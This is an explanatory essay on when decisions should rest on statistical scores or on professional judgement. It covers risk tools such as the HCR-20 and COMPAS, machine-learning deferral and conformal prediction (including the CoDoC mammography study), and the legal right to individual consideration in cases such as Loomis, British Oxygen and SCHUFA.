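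Sexual offending is an exception, because assessors' final judgement seems to have made predictions worse. Chevalier cites a 2009 analysis by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, who measured, in standard deviations, the gap between the average ratings of reoffenders and other offenders. The gap was 0.67 for statistical tools and 0.66 for the summed items of a structured tool, but only 0.46 for assessors' final ratings. These gaps correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.68 for the first two and 0.63 for the third.

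Most of the research does not test the professional's final judgement. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* reviewed 191 studies of the tool's second version and found that 92% relied on added-up scores, which is not how clinicians are supposed to use it. Viljoen and Goossens found that total scores beat unstructured judgement in a pooled analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 judgements. Their analysis is good evidence for having a list, but it doesn't show much about who should have the last word. It is also better than the field's previous evidence, as an earlier review by Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues found that 89% of the primary studies behind the same conclusion had serious flaws.

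Some of the researchers have a stake in the results. Two of the HCR-20's developers supervised Guy's dissertation. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a guide for practitioners, cites a finding that studies by a tool's designers reported about twice the predictive accuracy of independent studies, for both statistical and structured tools. The guide also notes how limited all these tools are. In one analysis of 73 samples, only 41% of the people classed as high risk by violence prediction tools went on to commit a violent offence.

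A clinician who works through a fixed list usually predicts violence about as well as a formula does. Defenders argue that prediction is only part of her job. A hospital also has to decide what treatment Mr Hale needs and where he can safely live, and the formulation helps with both. Meehl's followers could reply that the hospital can take the prediction from a formula and leave the plan to the clinician. That division is harder when the plan changes the risk, as it would if Mr Hale agreed to live in another town.

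### Why discretion survives detailed rules

An organisation's rules may give the model the last word, but its staff may still make exceptions. The political scientist Michael Lipsky explained why in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. He studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public, and argued that their everyday decisions add up to the policy people actually experience.

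In Lipsky's account, these workers keep their discretion partly because their cases are too varied for any set of instructions. They also have more clients than they can serve properly, and their agencies give them conflicting goals, such as treating everyone alike and responding to each person's needs. Managers rarely see them deal with clients. Adding more rules may even increase discretion, because a welfare office with a huge and constantly changing rulebook can enforce only some of it, and the caseworker chooses which parts.

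*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes caseworkers in homelessness services whose official rule favours the most vulnerable household, but whose superiors often judge them by how many households stay housed. The most vulnerable household may not be the one that would benefit most from a place in transitional housing, which is scarcer and more stable than an emergency shelter. A caseworker who sees that another household would benefit more has a reason to depart from the rule.

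A caseworker can't override the rule every time, because places and her managers' patience run out. Pokharel and colleagues therefore treat overrides as a budget. Suppose she has two decisions left and one override. In their simplest model, half the time the rule already picks the household that would benefit more, so an override would gain nothing. Suppose that in the other half it would gain an average of ten extra weeks of stable housing. Saving the override for the second decision is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 weeks, so she should use it now only if it would gain at least that much. More generally, she should use her overrides early if the gains are all similar, but wait for an emergency if most are modest and a few are enormous.

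Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St Louis. They had to infer the usual rule from past assignments, so an "override" in their data is a departure from that pattern, and the caseworker may not have seen it as an override. Overrides towards a type of housing were more common when places in it had recently opened up. Overrides were also most frequent on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that.

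Defenders can read the first result as sensible rationing by people who know which beds are free. It may look like luck to a family that arrives on a Thursday in a month when the beds are full. The records do not show whether departing from the scores helped.

### Why professions turn to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter offered an explanation for why so many professionals have accepted scores, even if they are often good at their work. He argued that professions tend to adopt strict quantitative rules when powerful outsiders distrust them. A distrusted profession needs a method that a hostile critic can check, or at least one that doesn't appear to depend on who applied it, whereas a secure profession can say that a decision rests on its members' judgement.

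Porter contrasts British actuaries with the United States Army Corps of Engineers. In 1853 the actuaries told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace an experienced actuary's judgement of whether an insurance company was sound, and they had enough standing to resist having one imposed. The Corps faced objections to its dams and other water projects from railways, electricity companies and rival agencies. Over several decades, the Corps turned cost-benefit analysis from a loose practice into increasingly uniform rules.

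If Porter is right, the spread of scoring is weak evidence that professional judgement was inaccurate. Mrs Lane's agency might adopt a score after a scandal because a director can defend a number to a newspaper more easily than an assessor's impression. But this doesn't show that the outsiders were wrong to be suspicious. People a profession has treated badly have good reason to want something they can check.

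Distrust of professional judgement can lead to more documentation rather than a formula. Guy describes a security review that called for a system to document decisions about risk after several high-profile incidents at British high-security hospitals. Clinicians responded by expanding the HCR-20 from 20 items to 45, adding items on suicide, escape and vulnerability to other patients. They recorded much more than before but still made the final judgement themselves.

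### Bias and inconsistency

The most serious objection to professional discretion is that it also allows prejudice and chance to affect ratings. An assessor who can raise Mr Hale's rating because of his former wife can also raise it because of his accent. Another assessor might not raise it at all, much as the insurance underwriters in Kahneman's audit set different prices for identical policies. Palo Alto University warns that discretion can introduce bias when assessors have not learned how culture affects behaviour, but also that a fixed tool may miss risks specific to a culture.

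Defenders answer that good professional practice already includes checks on this, beginning with training. The study of neonatal nurses is encouraging because researchers turned the signs they had uncovered into a course for new staff. Such training depends on someone first finding cues that work, so it would do less for parole officers, who could learn to agree with one another without becoming more accurate.

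Written reasons are a second check. When an assessor has to rate 20 factors and explain her conclusion, a reviewer can see whether she disagreed with a colleague about the facts or about their importance. Guy argues that this makes decisions more consistent and easier to question. But the written reason may not be the real one. Kahneman and Klein accept that people often can't accurately explain their decisions, so an assessor influenced by someone's accent may sincerely write about "negative attitudes".

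That is partly why defenders also want peer review. A second assessor can rate the file without seeing the first rating, and the hospital can compare ratings across many patients to see whether some assessors are consistently harsher towards one group. Klein's "premortem", designed for project teams, could also help. Colleagues imagine that the plan has already failed and write down why, which makes it easier to voice doubts about a senior person's decision. But reviewers who share a prejudice will not correct it, and a second reading takes time that Lipsky's overloaded caseworkers rarely have.

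## The case for sending only uncertain cases to people

An agency that cannot give every file a careful second reading can usually give one to some of them. Many computer scientists think it should pick those files by a rule fixed in advance. Under this arrangement, which they call deferral, the model decides the cases it is likely to get right and a person decides the rest. Mrs Lane's assessor would no longer choose when to depart from a score. She would make the final decision only on the files the rule sent her.

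Supporters think deferral answers a worry on each side. Meehl's followers fear that professionals will treat almost every case as an exception, but under deferral the professional does not pick the cases. Defenders of professional authority fear that a formula will mishandle the people it doesn't fit, and deferral is supposed to send those people to someone who can ask questions. In their survey of the field, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) expect the model to make fewer mistakes in the cases it keeps, users to trust the system more, and staff to save time. All of this depends on how well the deferral rule picks out the model's mistakes.

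### Chow's reject option

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer. A system that answers less often makes fewer mistakes, but somebody has to deal with the cases it rejects. Chow's rule assigns each rejection a fixed loss, c, and rejects a case whenever the expected loss from answering is at least c. The proof is short, as *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) explains, because the best overall policy is to make the choice with the lower expected loss in each case.

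Suppose a system makes yes-or-no predictions, and the penalty is 1 for a mistake and c = 0.15 for sending a case to a person. The system answers yes at a score of 0.90, because the chance of a mistake is 0.10, which is below c. It sends a case with a score of 0.70 to a person, because the chance of a mistake is 0.30. It does the same for every score from 0.15 to 0.85. If c were above 0.50, it would never send a case to a person, since the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

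Mrs Lane's agency counts a missed case as four times as bad as a needless care package, so at a score of p it expects a loss of 4p from refusing care and 1 − p from providing it. Suppose a review is half as bad as a needless package, a loss of 0.5. The agency should then review a file when both expected losses are at least 0.5, which is true of any score from 0.125 to 0.50, including Mrs Lane's 0.25.

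An applicant with a score of 0.60 gets care without a review, although the odds of either outcome are nearly even. Review depends on how close the decision is after the agency weighs the harms, and for this agency the close decisions are at scores around 0.20.

### Comparing the model with the reviewer

A fixed cost unrealistically treats every review as equally useful. Reviewers also make mistakes, and they make more in some cases than in others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed cost with the reviewer's expected loss and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send the doubtful cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting these melanomas, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

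Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all mistakes count equally and review is free, the best rule compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's. They add that an organisation can easily include a cost for consulting the expert. The rule then becomes

defer if model's expected error > reviewer's expected error + cost of review

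Suppose a model has a 0.30 chance of being wrong about each of two applicants. The agency assigns a loss of 1 to a mistake and 0.05 to a review, so 20 reviews are as bad as one mistake. Assessors are wrong about 20% of applicants like the first, so review has an expected loss of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. This is less than the model's 0.30, so the agency should defer to an assessor. Assessors are wrong about 35% of applicants like the second, which raises the expected loss of review to 0.40, so the agency should keep the model's answer. Chow's rule would have treated both applicants alike because the model is equally uncertain about them.

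*Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general version, in which the organisation multiplies the reviewer's error by a weight before adding the cost. An agency might choose a weight of 0.7 if applicants find it easier to challenge an assessor's mistake than a model's. The second total would then fall to 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.295, just low enough to send the case to an assessor. An agency with very few assessors would send them the cases where their review would help most.

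Mozannar and Sontag also argue that developers should account for the reviewer when they build the model. They construct an example with two groups of people, a model too simple to fit both, and an expert who is always right about the larger group. Training the model for overall accuracy means compromising between the groups, so it may predict badly for both. The developers would do better to fit the model to the smaller group and send cases from the larger group to the expert. An agency that compared models by accuracy alone would probably reject the one that works best with its staff.

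Madras and colleagues conclude that if reviewers are more prejudiced against a group than the model is, the system should defer to them less often in that group's cases. Members of the group might get more accurate decisions, but they would have less chance to explain themselves to anyone.

Madras and colleagues tested their method with three simulated reviewers, one accurate, one strongly biased and one inconsistent. They partly invented the data because real records of people's decisions are hard to obtain. Deferral made the whole system more accurate, fairer or both. The tests are good evidence that a system can learn a reviewer's weaknesses when those weaknesses follow a pattern, but weaker evidence that real reviewers' weaknesses follow one.

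### What the rule has to know

To use learning to defer, an agency needs past files that contain the recorded facts, a person's decision and the eventual outcome. An overall error rate for its assessors isn't enough, because an assessor who is wrong about 20% of all applicants may be wrong about 35% of the difficult ones.

The assessors' error rate may also change once the system is in use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe how people may come to rely on a tool too much, start ignoring its alerts or gradually learn when to trust it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes. For the first applicant above, a rise in the assessors' error rate from 0.20 to 0.26 would reverse the decision to defer.

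A harder problem arises when the expert has information that the model lacks, because the rule has to decide which applicants an assessor should see before any assessor has met them. Mozannar and Sontag recognise this difficulty. A system might learn from past files that assessors do well with people who live alone, perhaps because they ask about relatives, but it cannot learn from the form that Mrs Lane's daughter is moving abroad.

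Mrs Lane would get a review anyway because her score is close to the threshold. But another applicant might score 0.05 because his wife looks after him. If she died the day after he sent in the form, his score would still be 0.05 and nobody would visit. An agency that relies on deferral therefore still needs a way for applicants and staff to request a review when the rule doesn't trigger one.

### Unpredictable outcomes and unfamiliar cases

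Hendrickx and colleagues describe two reasons a model may be likely to make a mistake, which they call ambiguity and novelty. In an ambiguous case, the recorded facts do not determine what will happen, so ten thousand more records like Mrs Lane's would not show which applicants will make an emergency visit. A novel case is too different from those the model learned from, so more records of similar people would help.

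Hendrickx and colleagues also classify errors as ambiguity when the model is too simple for the pattern it should fit, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. More data would not fix those errors, but a better model might.

When an outcome is unpredictable, a reviewer can help only by finding new facts, because reading the same form gives her no more information than the model had. An agency that defers such cases should have someone visit or telephone, not just pass the form to another person. If the assessor would still be wrong 30% of the time after a visit, the rule keeps the case with the model, because paying for the review would gain nothing.

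A model can be confident and wrong about a case unlike those it learned from. Suppose a model has learned from households of one to four people that each extra person at home halves the odds of an emergency visit. The odds are 1 to 3 (a probability of 0.25) for someone who lives alone and 1 to 24 (0.04) for someone in a household of four. Sister Agnes, who lives in a convent with eleven other elderly nuns, then applies. The model halves the odds eleven times and gives her a probability of about 1 in 6,000. This is too low, because the other nuns are too frail to help her. But the model is more confident about her than about anyone it learned from, so Chow's rule would never send her file to an assessor. Learning to defer would do no better, because the agency has no similar past cases from which to estimate the model's error or an assessor's.

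*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate rejection threshold for each class. This could help if a model regularly understates the risk of emergencies, but the agency would need to see the errors before it could set the thresholds.

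Another approach is to filter out cases that differ from the training data before the model scores them. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that developers can add such a filter to any model without knowing how the model works. But this filter doesn't use the model's prediction, so it will generally miss ambiguous cases. A filter based on the model's confidence can catch those, though it is only as good as the measure of confidence. An agency worried about both unfamiliar and ambiguous cases would want both filters.

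For Sister Agnes, the filter could be as simple as "refer any household of more than four". A filter for medical scans is harder to design, because scans differ from one another in thousands of small ways and someone has to decide which differences matter. Hendrickx and colleagues list several sources of unfamiliar cases, including gaps in the training data, broken sensors, populations that change over time and deliberate attempts to fool the model. A filter designed for one of these may miss the others.

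### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate.

Suppose the agency's developers keep 99 past applicants out of the data they use to build the model. For each applicant, they calculate how surprising the outcome was, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to what happened. For someone with a score of 0.25, the surprise is 0.75 if she made an emergency visit and 0.25 if she did not. The developers put the 99 values in order and take the 90th smallest, say 0.80, as a cut-off.

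The set for a new applicant contains every outcome whose surprise is at most 0.80, which means every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. For Mrs Lane, the model gives 0.25 to an emergency visit and 0.75 to no visit, so her set contains both and the agency sends her file to an assessor. For an applicant with a score of 0.05, the set contains only "no visit", so the agency lets the model decide.

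A simple counting argument shows why the method works. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the other 99, her surprise is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the values are in order. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore at least 90 in 100, and whenever it is, her set contains the true outcome. More generally, with n past cases and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the value in position

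(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and the set contains the true outcome with a probability of at least 1 − α. A poor model can satisfy this too, but more of its sets will contain both outcomes.

The guarantee is an average over applicants, and over the samples of past cases the developers might have drawn, so a particular person's chance of getting a correct set may be below 90%. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants have common illnesses and their sets are right 95% of the time, while the other 100 have a rare illness and their sets are right 45% of the time. Then 855 + 45 = 900 sets are correct and the system achieves its 90%, even though it is wrong about 55 of the 100 people with the rare illness.

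If they had enough past cases, the developers could calculate a separate cut-off for people with that illness, or for any other group they thought of in advance. They could not calculate one for Mrs Lane alone, because no collection of past applicants matches her in every respect.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over all cases, including those the agency defers to people. If 600 of the 1,000 prediction sets contain both outcomes, those 600 must be right, because one of the two outcomes must happen. All 100 permitted errors could then fall among the 400 cases decided automatically, making a quarter of those decisions wrong. The agency therefore could not use the guarantee to claim 90% reliability for its automatic decisions.

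Conformal prediction doesn't solve the problem of Sister Agnes either, because the counting argument requires her to come from the same population as the past applicants, and she differs from them in the respect that matters.

### A deferral system for medical scans

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral system for medical scans built by researchers at Google, DeepMind and elsewhere. It works alongside a diagnostic model that the hospital already has and cannot alter. To set it up, developers need the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, such as a biopsy result, for each past case. From these they estimate the range of scores in which clinicians are more accurate than the model. CoDoC does not process the scans themselves. If the model's score for a new scan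 falls in that range, CoDoC sends the scan to clinicians, and otherwise it accepts the model's answer.

The largest test used past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, of whom 414 had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In the British screening programme, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares that procedure with CoDoC at two settings.

| Method | Cancers found | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
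|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

At the setting for fewer false alarms, the average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% fall in false alarms, though the rates in the table imply about 20%. At the other setting, CoDoC would cause ten more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The researchers still count it as no worse on false alarms because their test allowed a margin of five percentage points, which a screening service might consider too wide.

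CoDoC helped less consistently with chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka. It reduced false alarms for three of five commercial models but did not improve on the other two, which were already much better than the radiologists. To test whether a more complex rule could have helped, the researchers let the system use up to ten separate ranges of scores and trained it on the same cases they tested it on. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly improved on the two models alone. As with the second applicant in the earlier example, the model makes mistakes but the reviewer makes more.

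The system was tested only on historical data, not in a working clinic, so Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the research "purely theoretical" in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. The radiologists in the British records read every mammogram. They might read differently if they saw only the difficult third or so that the system sent them, and then the error rates on which the rule was based would no longer be accurate.

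Two later studies tested similar designs, though not CoDoC itself. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. The system performed slightly worse on outside data than on its developers' own. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* is another simulation on past mammograms. When a model served as a second reader, or settled only the cases it was highly confident about, human readings fell by 48% to 80.7% and slightly more cancers were found. The results also depended on how much the model's output swayed readers. This influence helped readers working alone but made teams of readers less accurate.

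### Testing deferral on a new population

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on women at an American community screening centre, a population the diagnostic model had not been trained on. The model became less accurate there and found 48.3% of cancers, compared with 50.0% for the centre's radiologists. The figure with CoDoC was 56.9%, at about the same rate of false alarms and with fewer than half as many human readings.

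This is encouraging for a hospital that buys a model developed elsewhere. But the researchers had first adjusted CoDoC using 8,783 cases from the same centre, including 139 cancers, with known diagnoses. They report that it still beat both the model and the radiologists when they adjusted it with only 40 local cases. So a system can learn where a model has become unreliable if someone supplies local results. A hospital that has just started using the model would have no such results, and even later its results may include no other patient like Sister Agnes.

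In the English data, CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the model gave more false alarms than human readers did, although CoDoC's inputs did not include the women's ages. The model's confidence scores must therefore have contained some sign of the problem. Deferral recovered much of the lost accuracy for these women, but the result was no more accurate than the human readers.

An agency can look for confident mistakes more directly by having assessors examine a random sample of the files the model would normally keep. This costs more than a filter and catches only some of the mistakes. But it doesn't rely on the model's confidence, so it would eventually find the widower whose score is still 0.05.

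### Two scores for the same applicant

Even a familiar case can have an uncertain score, because an equally accurate model might score it differently. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether such differences affected real decisions at a highly selective American university. They built two models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted, one trained on one year of past admissions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall but put 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

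Admissions officers saw one score from 1 to 10 beside each application, with 10 for the highest predicted chance of admission. The score came from one of two models, chosen at random. The officers did not know which one, and they saw no margin of error or warning that the other model disagreed. The experiment therefore tested how officers responded to an uncertain score, but not whether telling them about the uncertainty would have helped.

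For the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when the higher score was shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would still change an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The researchers also found no consistent effect among applicants to whom at least one model gave a 9 or 10, who were more likely to be admitted.

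Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the officers paid little attention to the scores or used them but ignored modest differences. They also note that the university used the scores only as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and that experienced staff read essays and recommendation letters before deciding. An agency that refuses care to anyone scoring below 0.20 gives its staff much less room to ignore score differences that are accidents of how the model was built.

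The models disagreed most in the middle of the ranking and least at the extremes, so their disagreement could help decide which applications to refer to the officers. At this university, referring every disagreement would have sent them almost three quarters of applications, while referring only disagreements of at least three points would have sent about a fifth.

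## The case that each person may ask to be treated as an exception

Under deferral, the widower whose score is still 0.05 gets a visit only if a filter or random check picks out his file. Some lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists think he should be able to ask for one. They argue that an organisation that may seriously harm someone owes it to them to consider whether its model suits them, however accurate the model is on average.

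Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that every model fits some people badly, and that nobody can list those people in advance, because a decision-maker who knew who they were could correct the model. They therefore argue that when the possible harm is serious, the decision-maker should assume that the person may be an exception, reversing the usual presumption. The decision-maker should inflict the harm only after taking enough care to rule that out.

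An organisation can violate this right and still make the correct decision, or respect it and make the wrong one. A judge who chose sentences by tossing a coin would get some of them right, but would still have treated every defendant badly. Cen and Raghavan separate violations of the right from mistakes because people often cannot prove a mistake. A defendant held in jail until trial, for example, can't show that he would have come to court if the judge had released him.

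Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, reach a similar conclusion from the idea that people can decide for themselves what matters to them. They think an organisation may subject people to a scoring system only under principles that each of those people could reasonably endorse. Their example is IMPACT, a system for rating teachers in Washington, DC. The city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011. A large part of the score was an estimate of how much each teacher raised pupils' test results, although the American Statistical Association warns that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in those results. Even if pupils benefited overall and the errors fell evenly across teachers, a teacher who lost her job has a complaint on this view, because she could not reasonably endorse a system that measured her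 own work so poorly.

### Individualisation, uncertainty and harm

Cen and Raghavan judge whether an organisation has taken enough care by considering what they call individualisation, uncertainty and harm. Two invented cases show how these work. Ms Ortiz has asked a bank to refinance her mortgage and may lose her house if it refuses. Mr Cole has pleaded guilty to burglary, and a judge is deciding whether to send him to prison.

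Individualisation is how much relevant information about the person a decision uses. A lending model that uses age, address and occupation is more individualised than one that uses only age and address. Ms Ortiz missed three mortgage payments two years ago while she was in hospital and has paid on time ever since. If the bank's model has only a count of missed payments, it will give her the same score as someone who missed three payments because he overspent. A bank employee could read a letter from the hospital, but most models can't use a kind of fact that was missing from their training data. A judge who learns on the morning of the hearing that Mr Cole looks after his disabled brother can take that into account.

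More detail can also make a prediction less certain. Suppose the court has records of 1,000 past offenders of Mr Cole's age with similar convictions, and 600 of them reoffended. His estimated risk is 0.60, with a margin of error from about 0.57 to 0.63. If the court then looks only at those who also cared for a relative, had a job and had finished drug treatment, only ten people remain, of whom six reoffended. The estimate is still 0.60, but the margin now runs from about 0.31 to 0.83, so the court has much less reason to trust it, even though these ten people are more like Mr Cole.

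Cen and Raghavan distinguish between epistemic uncertainty, which more information could reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which nothing known today could remove. The bank can reduce the first kind by asking Ms Ortiz why she missed the payments. The judge faces a great deal of the second kind, because whether Mr Cole reoffends will depend partly on friends he hasn't met and jobs he hasn't applied for. Their extreme example is deciding at birth whether to lock someone up for life because he might one day commit murder, when nobody could know enough about a newborn to justify it.

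The third part, harm, determines how much information and certainty the decision-maker needs. The threshold formula from the first section, C1 / (C1 + C2), can show how this requirement rises when acting inflicts harm.

| Decision | Needless harm (C1) | Failure to act (C2) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a small loan | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Refusing to refinance a home | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
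| Imprisoning someone because of his risk | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |

The values in the table are invented, and only the ratio within each row matters. With these values, a bank could refuse a small loan to someone with a 25% chance of default, but a judge could not imprison Mr Cole because of his risk of 0.60. The first two rows are both about lending, which fits Cen and Raghavan's view that no clear line separates areas that suit models from those that don't.

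The right to be an exception requires more than a higher threshold. If Mr Cole's estimated risk were 0.95, the formula would give the same answer whether the estimate came from 1,000 similar people or from ten. The right would also require the judge to ask how good the estimate was and whether anything about Mr Cole made it a poor guide. If too much doubt remained, she should choose the less harmful option. A quick check might be enough for a small loan.

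Cen and Raghavan leave other writers to work out how to measure harm. This is a serious gap, because two conscientious judges could agree with everything above and still demand very different amounts of care. The option that harms Mr Cole less may also be more dangerous for his neighbours.

Their proposed complaints procedure, adapted from American employment discrimination law, deals with part of this second problem. It has three stages. Ms Ortiz would first show that the bank had not properly considered harm, individualisation or uncertainty, perhaps because it never asked whether a count of missed payments suits people who have been ill. The bank could answer that doing better would take significant resources or do disproportionate harm to others. She could then win by proposing an alternative that avoids both, such as reading one letter from each applicant who says that illness caused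 the missed payments. At present, she would probably have to challenge the model's overall accuracy, and a bank with a good model would usually win.

### A policy with room for exceptions

English law has a long-standing rule that a public body with discretion must not "fetter" it by following a policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The Board gave grants to companies that bought industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each.

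The company lost. Lord Reid accepted that a body handling many applications will almost certainly develop a policy, perhaps one precise enough to be called a rule, but he said it must not refuse to listen to anyone with something new to say. The Board had listened to British Oxygen, so it was entitled to keep to its policy.

A score with a threshold is a precise policy in this sense. An English council could probably refuse home care to people who score below 0.20 in ordinary cases, as long as it was willing to consider a letter explaining, for example, that the applicant's daughter was moving abroad. A council that told its staff never to depart from the score would be open to legal challenge. But the rule against fettering discretion protects people only where Parliament has given the public body discretion. If an Act fixed the outcome for everyone below a certain score, the council would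 have no discretion to fetter.

In the United States, the clearest legal requirement to consider the individual comes from death penalty cases. During the 1970s, many states made the death penalty mandatory for certain crimes, partly to make sentencing more consistent. According to Cen and Raghavan, this made sentences less able to reflect how blameworthy each defendant was, and some juries refused to convict murderers because a death sentence would automatically follow. In *Woodson v North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a mandatory death sentence and required courts to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime.

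*Lockett v Ohio* (1978) extended this to a law that allowed too few exceptions. Sandra Lockett had driven the getaway car for a robbery in which another man shot a pawnbroker. Ohio's law required a death sentence unless the judge found one of three mitigating facts, and a minor role in the crime was not among them. The Court held that whoever chooses the sentence must be free to consider anything about the defendant or the crime that the defendant offers as a reason for a lesser sentence. A points table that counted only three mitigating facts would also exclude other reasons for a lesser sentence.

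The Court based these rulings on how serious and irreversible an execution is, which fits Cen and Raghavan's idea that the burden should grow with the harm. In 2012 it applied similar reasoning to life sentences without parole for juveniles. It has not required the same for ordinary prison sentences, though Cen and Raghavan cite the legal scholar William Berry, who argues that it should for every felony.

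### What Wisconsin allowed in *Loomis*

Eric Loomis challenged the use of a score in an ordinary prison sentence. Prosecutors in Wisconsin said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge mentioned "the risk assessment tools" among his reasons for ruling out probation, and gave Loomis six years in prison and five years of supervision.

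Loomis argued that the score violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. He also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS should not have taken his sex into account. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but restricted the use of such scores.

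*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016) allows judges to consider a COMPAS score when they look for low-risk offenders to divert from prison, assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, or set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. Even in decisions about supervision, the score may not be the deciding factor, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

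Permitted uses of a score are hard to distinguish from forbidden ones. If a judge decides, partly because of a man's score, that he cannot live safely in the community, the man usually goes to prison. The court relied on the requirement for independent reasons to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones.

The court also required every sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores to carry a written warning that the method is secret, that the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual, and that some studies have found that COMPAS may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The warning must also state that nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's population, and that its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole.

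On accuracy, the court noted that Loomis could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal history. But he could not check how COMPAS weighted the answers. On individual sentencing, Bradley reasoned that a score gives judges more information and so helps them fit the sentence to the person, provided they are free to disregard it. She quoted guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department, which expected staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases because of circumstances it did not capture.

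Cen and Raghavan object that the court still defended the tool by citing its accuracy across a population and never required anyone to ask whether it suited Loomis. They also cite a Harvard Law Review commentary, which argued that a judge who knows only that a score is imperfect can't tell how far to discount it. This criticism is fair, because a warning that "some studies" raise doubts does not help a judge decide whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or a 4.

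Abrahamson, a judge who agreed with the result in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wrote separately that a sentencing court must put on the record a meaningful process of reasoning about the tool. That requirement would do more to expose careless use. The case was a weak test of the new limits because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted that he had given it little or no weight.

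### Article 22, SCHUFA and the British rules

European law relies more on a right to involve a person than on warnings. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Critics such as Tech Policy Press, in *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability*, warn that this adds a human reviewer without ensuring that the reviewer does the job well.

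The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an organisation can have an employee approve every score. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed it in the SCHUFA case, in which a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The company described its methods in general terms but, much like the makers of COMPAS, said the weights were a trade secret. It also argued that lenders made the decisions and it only supplied information.

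The Court rejected that argument for any score on which the lender "draws strongly". Otherwise, SCHUFA could decline to explain a score because the bank had made the decision, and the bank usually could not explain the score either. The ruling still allows credit scoring under the exceptions in Article 22, but it makes it much harder for a scoring company to avoid the rules by saying that a bank employee made the decision. For Ms Ortiz, the important question would be how often the bank's staff lend to people with scores like hers.

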